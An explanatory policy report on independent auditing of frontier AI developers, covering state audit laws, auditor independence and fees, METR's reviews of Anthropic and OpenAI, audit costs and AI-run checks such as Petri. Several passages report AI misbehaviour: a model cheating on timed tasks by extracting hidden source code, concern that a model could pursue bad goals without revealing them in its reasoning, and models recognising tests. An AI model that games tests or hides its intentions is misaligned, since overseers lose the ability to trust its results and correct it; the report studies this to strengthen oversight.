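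Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids this only during the audit, so an auditor can accept a job the day after signing a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period both for auditors moving to a company they audited and for company staff moving to its auditor.

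The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, a Chamber representative warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". The criteria under SB 813 are due a year before the register opens, which partly answers this objection. But auditors that don't seek designation can register without meeting those criteria, and customers may not notice the difference.

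Virginia has so far ordered only a study. HB 797, which the governor approved on 8 April 2026, tells a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for such organisations is feasible and what effect it would have, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The commission's report was due on 1 November but does not appear to be public yet. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that Virginia's legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. (The group campaigns for such laws and testified in favour of California's.)

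### The audited company pays

All of these laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. One defence is that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light.

Andersen had one of the best reputations in its profession to protect, but that did not stop it from approving Enron's accounts. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work.

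Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Until then, American accountants had largely supervised themselves. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes standards and can fine or ban firms. It inspects the biggest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The act also stopped firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years.

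Under this system the audited company still pays the auditor, but the board now inspects the auditor's work. In 46% of the audits inspectors reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. Inspectors choose some audits because they are riskier, so these figures probably exaggerate how common the failures are. Even so, licensed professionals with decades of written standards regularly fall short, and without inspections few people would know.

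Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. California's SB 813 comes closest because the state's agency will be able to suspend an organisation's designation, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections of completed audits. In Illinois, nobody is responsible for reviewing the auditors.

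An oversight board might also be less effective for AI than for accounting, because there are few companies to audit. A big accounting firm has hundreds of listed clients and can afford to lose one. If an AI auditor had three clients that paid equal fees, losing one would cost it a third of its income. Who pays the auditor therefore matters more in AI than in accounting.

#### Other ways to pay

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 plants that tested a different system. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors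 at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund, or whether it would have happened without the repeat measurements.

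Some AI audits would suit this system well. A second team could measure the 98% refusal rate again and catch an auditor who had made it up. A judgement about whether managers take safety seriously is much harder to recheck, because two honest auditors might disagree.

Illinois can already charge large frontier developers a fee, split between them in proportion, to cover the cost of administering the act, and it could pay for audits in the same way if the legislature allowed it. Purely random assignment would be risky while few auditors have the right skills and security. A regulator could instead choose from a short list of qualified firms and let the company object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues already insist that someone other than the audited company pay for AAL-3 audits.

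### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must do the audit, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The city's law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. Rejected applicants might then use the figure in court.

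For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a team that included 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted the notice for applicants. The 373 employers without a published audit didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it. The researchers call this "null compliance".

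Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had an incentive to conclude that the law didn't cover them. As with the four published tests out of ten, the results outsiders could see may not have been typical.

City officials did little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, operators sent about three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The department had found one possible violation among the 32 companies it checked, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies.

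Illinois should avoid the worst of this because its law covers only a few very large companies. From January 2027, they must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and according to Morrison Foerster the state will publish a list of those that do. Anyone will be able to check that list against the published audits to see which are missing. A company could still dispute whether its models exceed the computing threshold, but it would find it harder to escape notice than one employer among thousands. The comptroller's findings are more worrying for Illinois, since they suggest that officials can miss most of what is wrong if they lack the expertise or inclination to examine an audit.

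### Whether audits lend credit to weak practice

Critics fear that AI audits will make careless companies look responsible. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called this "audit-washing" in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund. An early case involved HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. In January 2021, the company announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. The audit had examined only one use of the software, for candidates early in their careers, and critics complained that the announcement made the audit sound much broader.

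A mandatory audit could mislead people in the same way. A company that received a favourable report in Illinois could tell customers that it had passed an independent safety audit. That would be roughly true even if the auditor had confirmed only that the company followed an undemanding framework.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its scope and assurance level, so that nobody mistakes three weeks of sending requests to one model for an investigation of the whole company. They also argue that even a limited audit provides more evidence than a company's own assessment. Both points are reasonable, but stating an audit's limits works only if people see them along with the conclusion.

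Neither California nor Illinois yet guarantees that the public will learn an audit's limits. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to list what they did not assess and any gaps in their access, but they give the report to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. Illinois requires publication and a description of the methods and evidence, but not a separate list of limitations. The company also writes the summary that most people will read. A simple remedy would be for the auditor to write that summary and include what the audit could not have detected.

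## What outside reviewers were shown and allowed to publish

No company has yet had to publish an audit under Illinois's law, but the evaluator METR has reviewed AI companies' confidential safety evidence since 2025 and usually publishes the terms of its reviews along with its findings. The reviews are voluntary, most concern Anthropic, and they fall well short of the higher assurance levels. They are still probably the best public record of what happens when a company shares confidential information with a reviewer and decides what the reviewer may publish.

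| Review of Anthropic | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What METR left out as a result | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Check for confidential information | Nothing | Risk is low |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Redaction, plus a veto over publication | Details in one criticism | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak |
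| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Redaction, plus a veto over publication | Nothing | Risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this |
| November 2026: speed of AI research at Anthropic | Redaction of anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Models are probably improving about twice as fast as before |

METR takes no payment for these assessments but discloses that AI companies have given it free tokens, which they normally sell.

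### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic argued in a pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared: the report with and without redactions, an internal team's draft critique of it, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR could also ask Anthropic staff questions.

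METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. The answers remain secret, but METR could describe how one of them changed. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

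METR checked other answers less thoroughly. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs would match. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The process could catch an honest mistake, as it did with the training pressure, but a company trying to deceive the reviewer would have had a good chance of succeeding.

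METR found Anthropic's redactions to the report justified. Of the removed details, only the estimates of computing power and some differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 mattered to METR's own assessment. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that METR received this information. Anthropic then checked METR's review for confidential information and changed nothing, even though METR had three significant disagreements with the report. The main one was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without ever writing about them in its reasoning.

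### What a redaction statement adds

In a redaction statement, the reviewer says whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on it. In the example of the model that refused 98% of dangerous requests, an auditor might write, "The company removed the wording of 14 requests, which did not affect our conclusion," or, "The company removed our account of six unpublished tests, on which our conclusion depends." Without the statement, readers would see a blacked-out paragraph in both cases and couldn't tell whether the conclusion depended on what was removed. The statement also gives the company a reason not to remove important evidence, because readers would find out.

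In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. METR stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted details.

METR also checked the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its own report. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR agreed that publishing any of the five in full would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little about the risk from it, but thought Anthropic could safely release part of one.

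This check covered only what Anthropic had cut from the report, not what it had never put in. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public report. Some answers were important enough for METR to mention in its review. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic human check found nothing more worrying in those. Anthropic also disclosed problems with the method of one sabotage test, which probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. California's redaction rule also does not cover information that was never included.

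Readers of a redaction statement also have to trust the reviewer's judgement of what matters. Gyges, who doubts METR's independence because of its staff's social ties to AI companies, would have little reason to accept METR's judgement. Even an independent reviewer can't assess the importance of evidence the company never shared.

Finally, readers have to trust that the reviewer was free to publish the statement. In March and May 2026, Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's reviews, leaving no statement to read. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people might have noticed if one never appeared. There is no sign that Anthropic used the veto or threatened to. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked, and that would not appear in a redaction statement. METR said at the time that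 it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future.

### A sound conclusion from inadequate evidence

The May review is the best evidence that METR could criticise Anthropic under these terms. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

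METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic's summary left out. The lowest answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. The question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

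Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, and four then chose "unlikely". The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that people may be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

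METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that without other evidence METR would probably have disagreed with it. METR agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a key field of research. Readers could check some of this themselves, since Anthropic's system card had already disclosed the five higher answers and anyone could look for reports of automated research. But they depended on METR for the wording of the survey and the miscounted answer.

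Readers might never have learned about the miscount if METR had published only the final version of its review. Anthropic was expected to correct the error, so METR wrote a second version that assessed the report as it would stand after the correction and left out that criticism. It published both versions and recommended the original. It had done the same in March, when Anthropic's changes led it to drop two significant criticisms and six minor ones. Publishing both versions lets a company get credit for fixing a problem while keeping the evidence that the problem existed.

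### Four companies in one report

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies controlled them. According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages. According to METR's announcement, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed (Backlist, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*).

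METR (2026) told its supporters that such broad and deep access had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of one model when it goes on sale.

Reviewing several companies at once could also make it harder for any one of them to withhold evidence. If three companies let METR publish a figure and the fourth refused, readers would want to know why, provided the report named the fourth company. But if each company has to approve what is published, the public report could include only evidence that no company objected to sharing.

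### When the evidence is itself the secret

For the November 2026 assessment, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

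METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Readers can see some of the reasons for this uncertainty. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

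METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its rivals move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without giving away the redacted information.

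It is harder to publish evidence about the speed of research without revealing sensitive information than it is to publish the results of a refusal test. A company can report how many dangerous requests its model refused without publishing instructions for making a weapon. But the best evidence about the speed of research may be facts about how a company does its research, which a competitor would most like to know. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of information it considers commercially sensitive.

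The redactions matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as the accuracy of its reporting, and another expert might well have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment", partly because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Redactions therefore do the most harm where the science is least developed, even if the company has good reasons for them.

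The review still revealed something the public could not have learned from Anthropic's own report. In August, Anthropic had publicly called the speed-up from AI significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. An outsider who has read both versions can point this out without publishing the private one.

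### Six days at OpenAI

METR had much tighter terms for its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, a combined 18 working days, compared with nearly 140 for the November assessment of Anthropic. The investigation covered seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model, and OpenAI had the right to remove anything non-public.

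Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident and use it to show that serious incidents have not settled how much authority auditors should have. Each term limited what the researchers could establish. Without access to the model, they could not repeat an event with one detail changed, often the best way to test an explanation. Readers can see from a fixed list of questions what the researchers looked into, but the list may stop the researchers from following an unexpected lead. The right to redact non-public information was also broader than it sounds, because almost everything about an incident on a company's own computers is non-public until somebody publishes it.

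METR defends short investigations as a way to get basic facts to the public early, and it didn't present this one as complete. It put "brief" in the title, and METR's *Updates* lists a 28 July post on the questions a thorough investigation should answer and the access it might require. No law entitled METR to enter OpenAI's offices, so if it had insisted on better terms, the public might have had only OpenAI's account.

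This is a good argument for accepting the terms once, but a weaker one for not seeking a longer investigation afterwards. A short visit can give a company credit for openness and reduce the pressure for a longer one. OpenAI has since given outsiders more time. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. The early investigation was worthwhile, but its agreement should have set a date for a longer one with access to the model.

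### Terms to settle before a review begins

A reviewer has the most bargaining power before starting, when the company wants the credibility of an outside review and the reviewer can still walk away. Afterwards, the reviewer has signed a confidentiality agreement and may have spent months on the work. The agreement should therefore settle at least these terms in advance:

- **Publication.** The company can't block the review or change its conclusions. Both sides announce at the start that the review is under way and when they expect to publish it.
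- **Redactions.** The company can remove information only for listed reasons, such as the five in California's SB 53, and has to ask by a fixed date.
- **The redaction statement.** The reviewer writes it and can say that a redaction was unjustified. It covers important information that the company shared privately as well as text that the company removed.
- **Access and questions.** The reviewer can add questions as the work goes on and can publish a list of any material, models or interviews that the company refused.
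- **Corrections.** The reviewer publishes its findings on the company's original report, even if the company later fixes the problems.
- **Money.** The review discloses fees, free tokens and any other business between the two sides.

Even with these terms, the public would have to take the reviewer's word for what the redacted evidence showed. A company could reduce this dependence by letting a second reviewer, such as a government AI safety institute, read the unredacted review and state publicly whether it agreed. The company would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets, so it might reserve this for reviews like the November assessment, where the redactions covered most of the important evidence and experts could reasonably disagree about what it meant.

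## Cost, speed and the supply of auditors

METR needed more than eleven weeks to assess one question about one company, the speed of AI research at Anthropic. A system that covered the whole industry would need more tests for the additional models and more auditors for the additional developers, because each company has its own records, staff and computers to examine. Faster change would also require auditors to keep repeating work they had already finished.

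### What an audit costs

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure of one major model release about every 110 days. The pace now seems faster. Anthropic alone published at least five system cards between June and September 2026, about one every 24 days, although some covered smaller models or updates.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A separate AAL-1 audit for each of five releases would therefore cost $1.5 million to $3 million, which could exceed the cost of a single AAL-2 audit of the whole company. It would make more sense to examine what the models share, such as security and the process for approving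 releases, and then check only what is new in each model.

A legal filing should cost much less than an audit because it mostly summarises work the company has already done, but published estimates are hard to find.

Good tests are becoming more expensive too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and governments bid for them as well. Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model, and each question would lose much of its value once its flaw became public.

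### Days instead of weeks

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. They often have to share one connection with other testers, and the company limits how many requests it accepts. Suppose a tester wants to try each of 1,000 dangerous requests fifty times, and the limit is 20 requests a minute. The test would take about 42 hours on an unshared connection, but about a week if four teams shared it equally. A tester with only three days on the shared connection would have to drop more than half of the attempts, and would be less likely to catch a model that complies only occasionally.

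Even a finished test may not produce a usable result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion about the model's abilities partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

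Extra time just before release would help with some of this, but not with dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, and argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that deadlines are short and access is limited because testing is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the company. A law could set a minimum testing period, though a company competing with rivals would resist any delay.

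### Who could do the work

There seems to be no reliable count of the organisations that could audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and donors to pay for regular public estimates, so that lawmakers don't require more audits than auditors can do properly.

Anthropic and OpenAI are direct competitors, yet both have METR working inside them for the public's benefit, which suggests that the supply of auditors is small. Anthropic chose Accenture and METR as its embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choices but says that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

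Demand for AI auditors is growing. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, asks every frontier developer to embed evaluators from several organisations with different expertise. If five companies each embedded three teams the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 90 evaluators.

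Ninety people is a lot for work that requires such rare skills. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert in every role on the team that built the system, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands.

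Many people with these skills have worked for the companies they would audit. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in these developers, and that excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members do so if they disclosed it.

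Auditors would also struggle to meet other fields' standards of independence, because there are so few frontier developers to audit. In those fields, an auditor's independence is in question if more than 10% or 15% of its fees come from one client. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Auditors could also work for ordinary AI companies to stay under these limits.

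Larger firms could add staff quickly. The defence contractor Booz Allen, for example, already evaluates AI systems for clients and could work with AI safety specialists. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training university researchers, who have many of the necessary skills. But they warn that small auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, and recommend carefully limited legal protection for those who follow good practice.

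The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, pay them from an industry fee and assign them to companies. New auditors could then earn a steady income without pleasing the companies they assess. But the fee would be optional, so a company that disliked the arrangement could stay out.

### When a finding expires

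An audit describes a company's systems as they were when the auditor examined them. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies change their models, software and safeguards so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

A finding can also become outdated even if the company changes nothing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks that used Anthropic's models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the attacks. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign that AI had mostly carried out. An auditor who had judged the company's defences against the earlier kind of attack would have had to reassess them after three months.

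Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse when their stated assumptions fail, and that major events, such as a release or a serious incident, trigger a new review. Between reviews, software would monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes. Auditors would examine things that change more slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year.

For the 98% claim, software could check that the model's hash, system prompt and filter settings had not changed. It could also send the model 1,000 comparable requests each week and alert the auditor if the refusal rate fell below 97%. If the true rate stayed at 98%, chance alone would cause about two false alarms every three years. If the true rate fell to 96%, each weekly test would have about a 94% chance of triggering an alert.

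Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how much a system must change before it needs a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, but if it is too high, a company could make a long series of small changes without ever triggering a review.

Monitoring also has to cover real use, because tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began using it internally, which the company's existing tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access, created new tests based on those failures and added monitoring.

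### What internal auditors can do

Many large companies have internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues argue that frontier developers should consider having them too. Internal auditors can read sensitive material without taking it outside the company, and they stay long enough to see whether managers fixed earlier problems. They can also carry out a limited review of an unexpected risk in six to eight weeks.

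AI companies could make outside audits cheaper by keeping good records and checking fast-changing systems between visits. According to Gomez and colleagues, findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, and findings about how a company makes decisions last longest. But an audit of decision-making alone can miss serious problems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies for handling incidents but had not fixed known software flaws that attackers then exploited.

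Internal auditors can't replace outsiders because the company employs them and controls what the public learns. If they discovered that the company had run ten tests and published only the best four, they could tell the board, but the board could keep quiet. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. An outside auditor could still save time by using the internal auditors' work, provided the outsider repeated a sample of it.

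### Letting AI do the checking

AI systems can already run tests, read logs and compare documents with a standard. One of the best-documented tools is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, took over its development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

A researcher gives Petri a short instruction, for example to find out whether a model will deceive a user. An "auditor" model invents a situation and talks with the model under test. A "judge" model scores each conversation, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic first demonstrated Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions, and has since used it on every new Claude model.

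One weakness is that the invented situations look artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger studied tests of whether models cheat on programming tasks in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026). Petri's conversations passed as real use only 4.6% of the time. The figure rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditor model real system prompts, tools and code. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the artificial setting may not have distorted that result. However, models increasingly recognise tests, which makes any test result weaker evidence of their normal behaviour.

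These percentages do not show how often the judge model scores a conversation wrongly. The 2025 transparency index gives a rough idea of how often an AI agent makes mistakes when reading documents. The agent it used missed about eight indicators per company that the researchers had found.

Even a small error rate matters when problems are rare. Suppose a judge model reads 100,000 conversations, 100 of which contain serious misbehaviour. If it catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag 95 real cases and 1,998 harmless ones. People would have to read only about 2,100 conversations instead of 100,000, but more than 95% of the flags would be false alarms and the model would miss five real cases.

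More fundamentally, the judge may share the faults of the model it is checking. If both learned from similar data that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, the judge won't flag it. Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same ones.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lets testers use different companies' models as auditor, judge and target. This should reduce the overlap in what the models miss, though models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text. Testers can measure what remains by hiding known examples of misbehaviour among the conversations and counting how many the judge misses. This works only for kinds of misbehaviour people have already thought of, so people should also read some of the conversations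 the judge passed.

### Smaller developers and overlapping laws

A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the American state laws. For a company with $5 million in annual revenue, even a $300,000 audit would cost 6%. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) warns that overly strict security rules could keep small firms out of the market, and recommends matching the requirements to a company's risk and resources. It expects mandatory government standards to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden, and self-regulation to provide the least security and impose the lightest burden.

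The revenue threshold protects small companies well, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a developer that does not prioritise selling its models. Such a company could train a very capable model and still avoid the Illinois audit if it and its affiliates had little revenue. A simpler, cheaper audit for these companies would be better than none.

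The computing threshold will also become less reliable as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, in two years a company could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power. The company would fall outside the law unless legislators lowered the threshold.

Companies could save money by reusing compliance work across states. One safety framework could probably satisfy California, New York and Illinois, because their requirements are largely the same. A company that reported every incident within 72 hours would normally meet all three states' deadlines, though it would still have to send separate reports and follow the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

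It is harder to make one audit satisfy every government. The Illinois auditor mainly compares a company's conduct with its own framework, whereas Europe's code requires a detailed report on each model's risks. The same test results, security inspections and interviews could support both, but each would need a separate conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to endorse the standards of the oversight body they recommend, with variations for local law. This would spare companies a lot of duplicate work and let the same number of auditors cover more companies. But if every government relied on one audit, a mistake in it would mislead all of them, so at least some of the money saved should pay for a second team to repeat the most important checks.
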